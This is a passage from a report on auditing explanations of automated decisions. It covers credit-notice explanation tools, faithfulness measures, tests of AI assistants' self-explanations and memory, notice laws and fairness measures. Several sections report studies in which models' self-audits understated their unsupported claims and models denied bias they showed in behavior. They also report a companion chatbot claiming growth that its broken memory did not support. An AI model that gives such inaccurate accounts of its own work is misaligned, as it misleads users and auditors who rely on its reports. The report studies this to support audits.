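| Random inputs | 33% | No change | 2% |

The four SHAP sets that listed only harmful inputs easily beat the random baseline. One of the SHAP sets that ignored direction did much worse, with the model approving 24% of neighbors. LIME was only slightly better than chance on the neighbor test, and improving the inputs it named made applicants look a little riskier on average.

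The researchers also used a harder baseline for the perturbation test, replacing each named input with the one most closely correlated with it. The better SHAP sets beat this baseline in every comparison, and LIME beat it in 56%. A tool that doesn't beat it may have identified the right area of the credit file but the wrong item in it.

Even when the stated reasons were accurate, acting on them had small effects, because improving four of a model's 652 inputs rarely overturns a refusal. Blattner and colleagues recommend reading each named input together with the inputs related to it. For example, the number of late mortgage payments may stand for several measures of trouble with a mortgage.

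On the logistic regression, the two tests favored different tools. SHAP did better on one, where the model would have approved 9% of neighbors for the better SHAP sets and 18% for LIME. LIME did better on the other, where improving the inputs it identified cut the predicted risk by 12 points, compared with 7 for SHAP. If a lender had run only one test, its choice of tool would have depended on which test it ran.

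### How far the tools agreed

An applicant rejected by the same model could get quite different reasons depending on the tool. Blattner and colleagues counted how many of the four inputs two tools had in common:

| Pair of tools | Logistic regression | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the better SHAP sets | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Two LIME sets | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Any two sets | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Some of this disagreement was between near-duplicate inputs, such as two measures of monthly card balances. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 types, the better SHAP sets agreed on 2.3 of four types for the larger models. Broader groups raise agreement partly by chance, because there are fewer to choose from, so the correlations between inputs are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 100, the inputs chosen by two of the better SHAP sets had an average correlation of 45. For two LIME sets it was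 13, lower than the 17 for inputs drawn at random.

Agreement between tools is still weak evidence of accuracy, because tools built on the same software will tend to agree even when the software is wrong. For example, two lenders using the same faulty tool would send matching letters.

The reasons also depended on the model. Even the two models with the highest overlap, XGBoost and the larger neural network, shared only 30% of the named inputs for a given applicant when the better SHAP tools explained them. This is not necessarily a fault, because the models may have used different information, but it means that a lender should repeat its tests whenever it replaces the model.

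In a separate task, companies had to suggest changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. One tool found such changes for 98% of applicants under XGBoost, but it suggested an average of 235 changes each. For the larger models, the typical applicant's suggested changes shared only one input with the four reasons for refusal, so an accurate reason is not always useful advice.

The study has two important gaps. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so they could not test the last step, in which a lender turns inputs into the wording of a letter. And because there was no known right answer, the study could show that one tool beat another, or beat chance, but not that either tool's reasons were correct. Sudjianto and Burakov's 2026 simulation fills part of the second gap. They wrote the formula behind their data, so they could check the model's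 reasons against it.

The ranking of tools is based on software from several years ago, so it is a poor guide to what a lender should buy now. Auditors can still reuse the two tests, and especially the baselines, because a tool that does no better than randomly chosen factors should not be used to write applicants' letters.

### Three measures with three winners

Researchers have also proposed general measures of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did. Shanklin and colleagues compare three of them. In the formulas below, x is the applicant's data, s(x) is the model's score in favor of refusal, and R is the set of factors the explanation names.

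**Infidelity** applies to explanations that give each factor a weight. It compares the change in score that the weights predict with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

Here φ is the list of weights, I is a change made to the applicant's data, and φ·I is the predicted fall in the score. Lower is better, and 0 means every prediction was right.

**Sufficiency** asks whether the named factors are enough to produce the result by themselves:

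sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Lower is better, because a small difference means that little of the score is missing.

**Comprehensiveness** asks how much of the result disappears without the named factors:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Higher is better.

All three sound like reasonable tests of the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can conflict, using an abstract model with four factors. Suppose the factors are late payments, card balances, recent inquiries and a short credit history, and that the model gives these scores:

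| Factors counting against the applicant | Score for refusal |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except late payments | 8 |
| All except card balances | 17 |
| All except inquiries | 18 |
| All except short history | 19 |
| Only late payments and card balances | 1 |
| Only card balances and inquiries | 7 |
| Only inquiries and short history | 6 |
| Only late payments and short history | 5 |

Three explanations weight the factors differently, and each lists its two highest-weighted factors as the reasons. The weights are in the same order as the factors above.

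| Explanation | Weights | Reasons named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | Late payments, card balances | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | Card balances, inquiries | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Inquiries, short history | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. Removing only late payments lowers the score by 12, from 20 to 8, which matches the weight A gives them. A's other weights are also exact, so its infidelity is 0. C gives late payments a weight of 2, which is 10 too low, and its other three weights are each off by 2. Its infidelity is the average of the squared errors, (100 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 28.

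The order reverses on comprehensiveness, where C ranks above A. Removing both of A's reasons leaves inquiries and short history, and the score falls by 14 to 6. Removing both of C's reasons leaves late payments and card balances, and the score falls by 19 to 1. The measures conflict because this model's score depends on combinations of factors. Late payments matter most when the auditor changes one factor at a time, but they add little without the others.

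### Letting the purpose decide

The measures in the example conflict because they measure different things. Every number is exact, so better measurement would not remove the conflict. This supports Shanklin and colleagues, who disagree with some researchers' conclusion that such conflicts show certain measures are too unreliable for real use.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of reasons is ambiguous. "Late payments, card balances" could mean that the refusal depended on these two factors, or that these two would have been enough for a refusal. Until someone settles which meaning is intended, there is nothing definite to check. They would settle it by looking at the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

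A credit letter contains no weights, so low infidelity is useful to the lender's analysts but proves little about what the applicant reads. Sufficiency helps check whether the letter leaves out a principal reason, which is banned, since reasons that cannot reproduce the result have probably missed something. Comprehensiveness is more relevant to the applicant's interest in knowing what to correct. FinRegLab's neighbor test resembles sufficiency because it keeps the named inputs and lets the others vary, while its perturbation test resembles comprehensiveness because it changes the named inputs.

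Deterring discrimination and educating applicants can favor different reasons, so the purpose of the rules doesn't always determine which reasons a lender should give. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open how a lender should rank factors that matter only in combination. A lender can reduce the problem by requiring its reasons to pass both kinds of test, though this sometimes means naming more factors.

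The bigger worry is that the company usually chooses the measure. In the example, it could call any of the three explanations the most faithful and support the claim with a correct number. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that providers can use this ambiguity to select explanations that are hard to contest. A company can also choose a misleading explanation without bad intent. O'Shaughnessy reports research showing that data scientists have no reliable way to choose when explanation methods disagree, and that they tend to prefer methods that fit their intuition. A lender would welcome an intuitive explanation, but it may be wrong.

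As with the reference profile, an auditor should check that the company chose its measure before seeing the results. If it did not, the auditor should also calculate the other measures and look first at the cases where they give different results.

### Asking the assistant

Unlike a credit model, an assistant can usually give a clear reply when a user asks why it gave an answer. Because these explanations are so easy to get, companies are tempted to treat them as records of how the assistant produced its answer.

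Sun and colleagues tested such self-reports in their personalization study, which gave 12 models three facts about each invented user. After each task, the model listed every claim its answer made about the user and marked those that went beyond the evidence. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then judged the same answers. On a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human reviewer 95% of the time about whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

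The table shows the share of unsupported claims according to the model itself and according to the judge, for five of the 12 models.

| Model | Its own audit | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Among the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims in their own answers tended to make more of them. The model that reported the fewest actually made the most. The rank correlation was −0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, but with so few models the pattern is uncertain, and the plausible range runs from −0.90 to +0.06. Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label their own claims, so a lenient model can report few unsupported claims even when it made many.

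Self-audits were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When one answer had many unsupported claims and another had few, the model's audit identified the worse one between 58% and 83% of the time, depending on the model, and above 75% of the time for nine of the 12 models. A company could use self-audits to decide which of its assistant's answers to check first, but it should not use them to show that its assistant is more careful than a competitor's.

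In the same study, models were more cautious when asked about their inferences than when they carried out tasks. When the researchers asked models directly what they could infer about a user and on what evidence, the judge rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences. When the same models wrote a dating profile or described the user's apartment, the judge found that about 42% of their claims went beyond the evidence. Part of the gap arises because some of the tasks call for invention. But an auditor who only asked the models questions would have missed how often they went beyond the evidence in their tasks.

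Other research also suggests that models' accounts of themselves can be unreliable. Sun and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models showed little bias when asked about it but much more in their behavior. They also cite two 2026 studies of models' inner workings. Lindsey found that models can reliably detect some of their own internal states but are unreliable at identifying them. Pandey found that part of a model can register that a user's premise is wrong while the model still goes along with it. Self-reports therefore carry some information, and ignoring them would be a mistake, but a model's answer can fail to reflect what it has detected internally.

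An explanation can also be faithful and rest on a false fact. In a small trial with two invented users, Sun and colleagues had models keep a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 stored that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept this after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. If an assistant recommended a city apartment and gave that lifestyle as its reason, it might be accurately reporting what drove the recommendation. Checking the reason and checking the fact are separate jobs. (The instructions in this trial told models to keep earlier entries, which made corrections less likely.)

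### Comparing what a companion claims with what it did

Some claims can only be checked against a system's records. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) checked such claims for Lita, a companion chatbot they built and ran for about a month with nine colleagues in Japan. Lita had three kinds of long-term memory: facts about each user, patterns in the user's behavior, and a first-person account of how Lita itself was changing.

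The procedure starts with the system's statements about itself. For each statement, the auditor works out what the software would have to do for the statement to be true, and where that would leave a trace. The auditor then compares the statement with users' opinions, the log of everything written to memory, and the source code, and classifies it as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

Two of the three memories had never worked as designed. Lita was supposed to compare each new observation with earlier ones and raise its confidence in any that matched. The code compared observations by splitting them into words at the spaces, but the entries were in Japanese, which does not put spaces between words, so Lita never found a match. It discarded 73.6% of the observations in its memory for behavior patterns and never raised its confidence in any of them.

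Lita's description of itself included a claim that it was changing and growing through its conversations. The researchers had distilled this claim from Lita's stored entries four months before they discovered the fault. Only one of the nine users agreed with the claim. Users were more positive about Lita's memory. They rated "remembered what we talked about before" at 67% of the scale, and the memory for facts did work. They rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the midpoint, although the memory behind it was broken.

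So users rightly doubted one claim but had no way to judge another. Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that people can check claims about what they can observe, such as an assistant's tone, but cannot see how its memory works. A few successful recollections may then lead them to trust parts of the system that do nothing. The software fault is not in doubt, but this interpretation rests on a single small trial in which the users were colleagues and the researchers could not link anyone's ratings to their logs.

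An auditor can apply the procedure to statements that assistants often make, such as "I've learned that you prefer short answers" or "I won't use that memory again". For the first to be true, the system must have stored the preference and included it in later requests. The second requires a change to the memory system, which the assistant may be unable to make. Checking such statements takes both the log and the code, so an outside auditor needs the company's cooperation.

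### A test with a pass mark

Lenders have never had an official pass mark for the reasons they give, and assistant companies don't have one either. The following test combines the accuracy duty, FinRegLab's baseline and the reruns used to find which facts changed an answer. Its numbers are a starting point, and the company and the auditor should agree on them before anyone sees results.

1. Collect 200 cases, mostly from synthetic users. In 150 of them, stored facts should have changed the chance of some outcome, such as a refusal, by at least 20 percentage points. In the other 50, they should have made no detectable difference.
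2. Ask the assistant once, in the same conversation, why it answered as it did. List the facts about the user that it names.
3. Look in the log for each named fact. If one was not in the request, the explanation fails.
4. Rerun the request 200 times without the named facts and 200 times with only the named facts. Treat closely related facts as one.
5. As a baseline, rerun it without the same number of other stored facts, chosen at random.

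The stock options example shows how step 4 works. The assistant refused 34% of the time when it had all three facts about the user and 2% of the time when it had none, a gap of 32 points. Suppose it gave one of these explanations:

| Stated reason | Refusals without the named facts | Refusals with only the named facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4% | 5% | Real but incomplete |
| Age and bereavement | 2% | 32% | Accurate |
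| Beekeeping | 32% | 2% | False |
| "I tell everyone to see an adviser" | 34% | 2% | False |

The first explanation would pass a test that only removed facts, because the assistant almost never refuses when the user's age is removed. But age alone hardly ever produces a refusal, so the explanation omits a principal reason. The last explanation names no fact about the user, so removing the named facts changes nothing. But the refusal rate is low when all stored facts are removed, which shows that the explanation's claim is untrue.

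An explanation passes if removing the named facts closes at least half of the gap, keeping only those facts preserves at least half of it, and removing them has a clearly larger effect than removing the random ones. Half is a lenient standard, and a company might require 80% for medical answers. In the 50 cases where stored facts made no difference, an explanation passes only if it gives none of them as a reason.

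A case counts as a failure if the reruns cannot settle it. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by running too few tests. This rule follows the CFPB's approach to lenders, which had to be able to show that their explanations were accurate.

The assistant passes overall if the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such explanations are accurate. With 200 cases, that allows up to 11 failures. The full test takes about 170,000 runs, not counting the search for suitable cases, so a company would probably automate it and repeat it only after major changes. The auditor should read every failure in which the real cause was a trait such as age or health and the assistant gave a harmless-sounding reason, because false reasons can hide discrimination.

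If an assistant fails this check, the company should stop presenting the assistant's explanations as the reasons for its answers. It can instead show the user which stored facts were included in the request, as long as it labels them as information the assistant received and does not claim that they determined the answer.

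## Telling the user and letting them correct errors

A lender can identify the true reasons for a refusal and still word them so vaguely that the applicant learns nothing. Regulation B therefore sets rules for the wording, and the FCRA lets people dispute the data behind the decision. A company that runs an assistant likewise has to word its explanations carefully and give users a way to correct what the assistant got wrong about them.

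### Specific reasons, and few of them

The CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. This applies to the whole decision, so a lender that uses a scorecard and then a loan officer should still give about four in total. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. A lender that had enough information to decide cannot give an incomplete application as its reason.

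The FCRA's list of key factors behind a credit score is separate from the list of reasons for a refusal. It has up to four factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. A letter with both lists can therefore contain nine items that do not match across the lists, and the applicant has to work out that only one list explains the refusal.

Regulation B provides a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, such as "unable to verify income" and "no credit file", and a space for others. Lenders may not just tick the closest item when the true reason is not listed. Regulators caught one lender whose menu of reasons did not include the true ones.

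### Circular 2023-03 and its critics

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied these rules to models that use unusual data. Suppose a model rejects someone because of their profession, which it presumably uses to predict future earnings. The Bureau said a lender that gave the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, because the model scored the profession and not the income.

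In its other main example, a lender closes a customer's credit line because of where the customer shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. A similar case arose in 2008, when the FTC alleged that the card company CompuCredit restricted credit lines partly because customers had used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

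The CFPB argued that precise wording matters most when a factor is unexpected. Lenders do not have to explain how a factor relates to repayment, so the factor's name may be the only clue the applicant gets.

Within a month, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), two lawyers at Covington & Burling, objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*. They accepted the rule against ticking the closest item, which they described as decades old. But they argued that the shopping example goes further and in effect makes lenders explain how or why a factor counted, which the official interpretation says they need not do. They also saw a double standard, because the Bureau had said in 2022 the duty is the same for simple and complex models, and now it seemed to require more of lenders using complex ones.

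The first objection is weak. "Purchases at pawn shops" names a factor without explaining how or why it counted, just as "length of residence" does. But length of residence is one number, while a purchasing history may contain thousands of transactions, so a customer learns almost nothing from the label "purchasing history." The complaint about a double standard is stronger, although a single standard of specificity can still require more words for a more complicated factor.

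Mogilnicki and Stein also warned that the next leadership can easily rescind guidance written without public comment. The Bureau withdrew this circular and an earlier one, both on algorithms, in May 2025. The rule against ticking the closest item survived because it is in the regulation's appendix.

An auditor can turn the dispute into a test for an assistant by asking whether the user could find and check the record using only the wording of the notice. A notice that refers to "your preferences" fails this test, while one that refers to "a note from March 3 that you worry about taking medication" passes.

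### What a list of reasons takes for granted

Even a specific reason may not be much use. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines credit notices and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have produced a different result, such as "had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved you". Both give a few factors and leave out the rest. The paper identifies four assumptions behind both kinds of explanation.

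The first assumption, that a person can change one factor without changing the others, can fail. Suppose a lender's letter cites low income as the reason for a refusal. The applicant takes a better-paid job, but this resets their length of employment, and the lender refuses them again. Someone who stays in their job and waits for a raise improves on both factors, and may need a smaller increase in income than the letter implied.

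The second assumption is that a lender can tell from its data which change is smallest. Based on its data, one lender might count $5,000 of income as equal to a year in the job, while another might count $10,000 that way, so the two could give the same person different reasons. Neither figure reflects how much money, time or effort the change would take for that person.

The third is that the factor matters only for this loan. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance would be foolish to stay because a lender mentioned length of employment.

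The last assumption is about the model. Lenders retrain their models, so advice may be out of date by the time an applicant has followed it. Increasing a factor that counts in an applicant's favor also doesn't always help. A model might give higher scores to people with two to four years in a job than to those with five or more, and a letter that says only "length of employment" would lead a long-serving employee to stay even longer. Many credit decisions also set an interest rate, so an applicant who follows advice on how to get a loan may end up with an expensive one.

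Better advice would require the lender to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on applicants' lives to respect their choices. The lender would also still choose which true reasons to mention. A list limited to things applicants can change could hide that something they cannot change, such as race, decided the case.

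The first assumption causes less trouble for assistants, because a user can often change a stored fact in seconds without changing anything in their life. This solves the problem if the fact is wrong, but deleting a correct fact may make other answers worse. The 71-year-old who asked about stock options could delete their age to get a full answer, but the assistant would then lack it in conversations where it helps, such as one about pensions. The assistant should therefore offer to leave a fact out of one answer without deleting it.

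The autonomy paradox is more serious for assistants because they may already have the health and family details that a lender would have to collect. An explanation should use only the facts that affected the answer, even if other facts would make the assistant's advice more persuasive.

### Whether notices help people

Barocas and colleagues argue from examples, so they cannot show how often these problems arise. The FinRegLab study gives some idea of the limits. Improving the inputs that the better tools identified would have won approval for only 13% of the applicants the larger models rejected.

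Evidence from related disclosures is more encouraging. In 2021, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman published an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom received emails saying they could view their credit score. Those borrowers were slightly less likely to fall behind on payments. In a study that the FTC reported to Congress in 2012, about 1,000 people reviewed their credit reports with a trained helper. About a quarter found an error that might affect their score, and four in five of those who filed a dispute got a change to their report.

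Neither study tested whether rejected applicants read the letter, understand the reasons and act on them. A score is also simpler than a list of reasons, and most people check their credit file without help. These results support giving people access to their data, but they do not show that a typical credit notice works.

A company can test its notices by giving 200 volunteers an assistant with a planted error about them, such as the wrong age, and showing each half of the group a different notice. It would then ask the volunteers what the assistant had left out and which fact was responsible, and count how many corrected the error. If 60 of 100 people correct it after one notice and 25 of 100 after the other, the 35-point gap is far larger than the margin of error of about 13 points. The company should not rely on how much people liked the notice, since people can like a friendly message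 that they have misunderstood.

### Disputing a credit file and editing a memory

Under the FCRA, a consumer can tell the credit bureau what is wrong in a credit report, and the bureau must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days. The bureau passes the dispute to the company that supplied the information. If the item is wrong or incomplete, or nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. If the investigation doesn't resolve the dispute, the consumer can add a short statement to the file.

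Editing an assistant's memory looks much easier, but the credit procedure covers some problems that a delete button does not.

| | Credit report | Assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The bureau, after checking with the supplier | Usually the user, immediately |
| True but unwelcome facts | They stay until they are too old to report | The user can delete them |
| Facts nobody can verify | The bureau must correct or delete them | They may stay until the user notices them |
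| Deleted facts that return | The supplier must certify the fact, and the bureau must tell the consumer | The software may extract the fact again from an old chat |
| Past recipients | The consumer can have the bureau notify recent ones | The user may not know which answers used the fact |

Users have more power than borrowers to remove accurate information because the two kinds of record serve different people. A credit file exists to inform lenders, who would stop trusting it if borrowers could remove their late payments. An assistant's memory is supposed to serve the user, so the company rarely needs to keep a fact that the user wants removed.

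Companies should copy the consumer credit rule on facts that nobody can verify. If the log shows no source for a memory, or shows that it was only a guess, the assistant should ask the user to confirm it before using it in an answer that matters.

They should also prevent deleted facts from returning. One way is to mark the original message so that the memory system skips it in future. This is better than keeping a list of forbidden facts, which would preserve the information the user wanted gone. Editing can work better than deletion when the assistant misunderstood something. In the earlier example of the vegetarian colleague, changing the note to "a colleague is vegetarian" makes the system less likely to repeat the mistake than deleting the note would.

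If a consumer asks, a credit bureau that deletes an item must notify lenders who received the report in the past six months and employers who received it in the past two years. An AI company with good logs could likewise show a user which earlier answers used a false fact. For example, a user who corrects their age should learn that the assistant used the wrong age in last month's advice on vaccines.

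### Deleting a fact but keeping the conclusion

Suppose a user tells an assistant they have diabetes, and the assistant stores the diagnosis. It later adds the notes "prefers low-sugar recipes" and "manages a long-term illness". If the user deletes the diagnosis, the other two notes still reveal it. A summary written before the deletion may also reflect the diagnosis without mentioning the illness.

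The company has to record which memories came from which others so that, when a user deletes a fact, the software can find the notes based on it and either remove them or ask the user about each. If a note has two sources, such as a diagnosis and a separate request for recipes, asking is safer.

An auditor can check the result with two synthetic users whose histories match, except that one mentions the diagnosis and later deletes it, while the other never mentions it. Suppose the assistant refuses a request for a fasting plan in 9% of 200 runs for the first user and 2% of 200 runs for the second. The gap is 7 points with a margin of error of about 4, so some information about the diagnosis probably survived the deletion. Auditors should expect such cases, given what Jarin and colleagues found after deletions.

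### Colorado's law and its rules

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will extend notice and correction requirements beyond credit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems that influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services, though it has many exemptions. A company must let people see in advance that it uses such a system.

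If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe it in plain language and explain what part the system played. The notice must tell the person how to find out which system and version the company used, who developed it, and what types and sources of personal data went into it. The person can ask the company to correct inaccurate data, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the primary evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. Companies must keep records for at least three years, compared with 25 months under Regulation B.

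The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. Someone could therefore correct a wrong address, but could demand a change to the conclusion the system drew from it only by asking for a human review.

The statute does not expressly require the notice to give principal reasons, but the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have. The draft also covered inferences. If an employer rejected someone because a system inferred their socioeconomic status from their work history and location, the notice would have to identify both the inference and the data behind it. A landlord who used a risk score would have to show it to the tenant. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips concluded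 that employers could not use a tool if its vendor was unable to supply the reasons for an individual result.

The draft was less strict about the wording of reasons. It accepted "health condition information" as specific enough, although that phrase is about as broad as "purchasing history", which the CFPB had rejected.

The department issued a revised draft in October. By December 2 it had adopted rules that cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can decline a human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). An auditor can still use the August text as a model, but a company should check its legal duties against the adopted version.

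Lenders can use their federal credit notice as their Colorado notice only if it also meets the state's requirements. AFSA (2026), a trade group for consumer lenders, expected that adding a separate Colorado disclosure to the federal notice would be easiest. It complained that companies might have only two months to prepare.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies generally first get 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is undefined and not binding. From the opposite side, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the law for its exemptions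 and for not letting individuals sue.

Most answers from a general-purpose assistant will fall outside the law. It excludes chatbots that provide information or recommendations if nobody markets, configures or intends them for the decisions the law covers and their usage policy forbids that use. It also excludes personalized product recommendations, so it would not require a notice when the assistant shows only cheap laptops. An employer that set up the same assistant to rank job applicants would lose the exclusion.

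A second Colorado law that starts on the same day does cover chatbots and requires their operators to estimate users' ages and protect minors, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Assistants may then mistake more adults for children, which makes a good correction process more urgent. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect that day, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that many systems may fall outside them because the state's privacy law covers only certain businesses.

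### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

European law requires more explanation of how the data led to the result. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that they might not pay. The applicant asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025.

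Under the GDPR, people subject to certain automated decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

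Giving only "length of residence" as the reason would therefore probably not satisfy the Court, although it satisfies Regulation B. The Court's suggestion is a kind of counterfactual explanation, so it has the problems that Barocas and colleagues identified. It works better for contesting a result than as advice on how to live.

This right applies to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An assistant's product suggestion would rarely qualify, while an automated refusal of an account or a service might. The GDPR's general rights to see and correct personal data apply even without such a decision.

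### A poor notice and a good one

In the stock options example, the assistant was much more likely to refuse when it knew both that the user was 71 and that they had recently lost their spouse. A company might be tempted to write:

> We tailor responses to your profile and our commitment to your financial safety. Please speak to a qualified adviser.

This sounds considerate, but the user cannot tell which facts mattered, whether they are correct or how to get the explanation they asked for. A better notice would be:

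> The assistant did not explain how to buy stock options. Two saved facts made it much more likely to refuse: your age (71, from a chat on March 3) and your recent bereavement (from a chat on May 12). You can get an answer without these facts, correct or delete them, or report a problem.

The user learns from the second notice what the assistant withheld. The notice lists both facts because neither had much effect alone, and it omits the beekeeping, which had no detectable effect. The user can use the dates to find the original chats. The notice does not include the reason bereavement made a refusal more likely, and the company may not know it.

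The offer of another answer is the most useful part. With only the beekeeping left in memory, the assistant refused 2% of the time, so the user would almost certainly get the explanation. The offer also avoids outdated advice, because the same version of the assistant can answer immediately.

The company should say that the saved facts "made it much more likely to refuse" only if it has tested this. It cannot run 1,600 tests for every request, but it can test common combinations in advance with synthetic users. If it has not tested a combination, it should write "The assistant had these saved facts when it answered", which is weaker but true.

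### Showing the notice at the right time and place

On a shared tablet, the better notice could let a relative read about the bereavement. The screen could first show "Two saved facts affected this answer" and reveal the facts only when the user taps the message. A voice assistant should not read them aloud, and previews on a locked phone should not include them. Colorado's August draft called for written notices through two channels where possible, such as email and post. That helps ensure a job applicant sees a rejection, but doing the same for an assistant would spread the user's private facts to more places.

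The 30 days that lenders have to give notice is also too long for medical advice. There, the notice has to come with the answer. If the company later discovers that a false memory affected a medical or financial answer, it should contact the user then, even if the user never complained.

The company can send fewer notices by grouping them by cause. If two memories affect 30 answers in a month, the user needs only two explanations with links to the answers, as long as the company still immediately reports any omission that could cause harm.

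Under Regulation B, a lender that does not give its reasons automatically must allow applicants 60 days to request them, and then has 30 days to reply. Waiting for a request saves the lender work but leaves out people who do not know what to do with the offer. Colorado's statute combines the two approaches by requiring a basic description for everyone and more about the system and data on request. This suits assistants well, because the user can get the details with one tap.

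Some users will try to exploit the explanations. If an assistant tells a 15-year-old that it guessed their age from chats about homework, the teenager can delete those chats and try again. The company should say that it believes the user is under 18 and offer a way to prove otherwise, but it can keep the clues private. It should still show the clues to the auditor, who needs to check whether they lead the assistant to mistake adults for minors.

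For most advice, the risk that users will game the system is a weak reason for secrecy. A borrower who fakes an income can cause the lender a loss, but a user who removes their age to get a plain explanation of stock options mostly changes their own answers.

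## Comparing treatment across groups of users

A company's explanations can all be accurate even when one group gets worse results than another. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. It refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants born in the United States and 250 of 1,000 born abroad. All 350 refusal letters accurately give "length of residence" as the reason, but no applicant can tell from their own letter that the lender refused applicants born abroad two and a half times as often.

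Suppose the lender could have refused people with late rent payments instead. This rule would predict defaults equally well, but it would turn away 100 people born in the country and 130 born abroad. Someone has to compare the two groups and then the two rules to discover that the lender could have refused 120 fewer people born abroad.

### Treatment and impact

Discrimination law has two concepts for such cases. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. The address rule is neutral because the lender applies it to everyone. If the lender had adopted it to exclude immigrants, it would be disparate treatment.

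Until July 2026, the official interpretation of Regulation B described an "effects test" for neutral practices. A practice could be illegal if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with a smaller disparity. The address rule meets a business need because it predicts defaults. It would still fail the test, because the lender could meet the same need with the rent rule and refuse fewer immigrants.

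### Measuring the gap

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), an early paper from the FinRegLab project on explanation tools, used two measures common in the industry.

The adverse impact ratio is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. In the example, it is 75% divided by 90%, or 0.83. A rule of thumb from US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the address rule would pass, even though it refuses immigrants 2.5 times as often. The ratio is even less useful for an assistant that rarely refuses. If it refuses 5% of one group and 7% of another, the ratio is 0.98. An auditor should therefore report the refusal rates themselves.

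The standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the averages are 700 and 680 and the standard deviation is 80, the standardized difference is 0.25. This measure can reveal a gap among people who were all approved, which matters if the score also sets the interest rate.

Blattner and colleagues found that different measures ranked the same models in different orders. An auditor should choose a measure before seeing the results, as with measures of faithfulness.

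A raw gap between groups doesn't show its cause, since one group may have more debt, so analysts also compare applicants with similar finances. But this adjustment can hide a problem. The lender in the example refused everyone who had lived at their address for less than two years, so the gap disappears if an analyst compares only people who have lived at their address equally long. That shows the lender applied its rule evenly, but it doesn't show that the lender needed the rule. An auditor should report the gap with and without each disputed factor.

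### Estimating race from a name and address

Mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but Regulation B generally bars other lenders from asking about it. For other loans, analysts therefore estimate race, usually from the applicant's surname and neighborhood.

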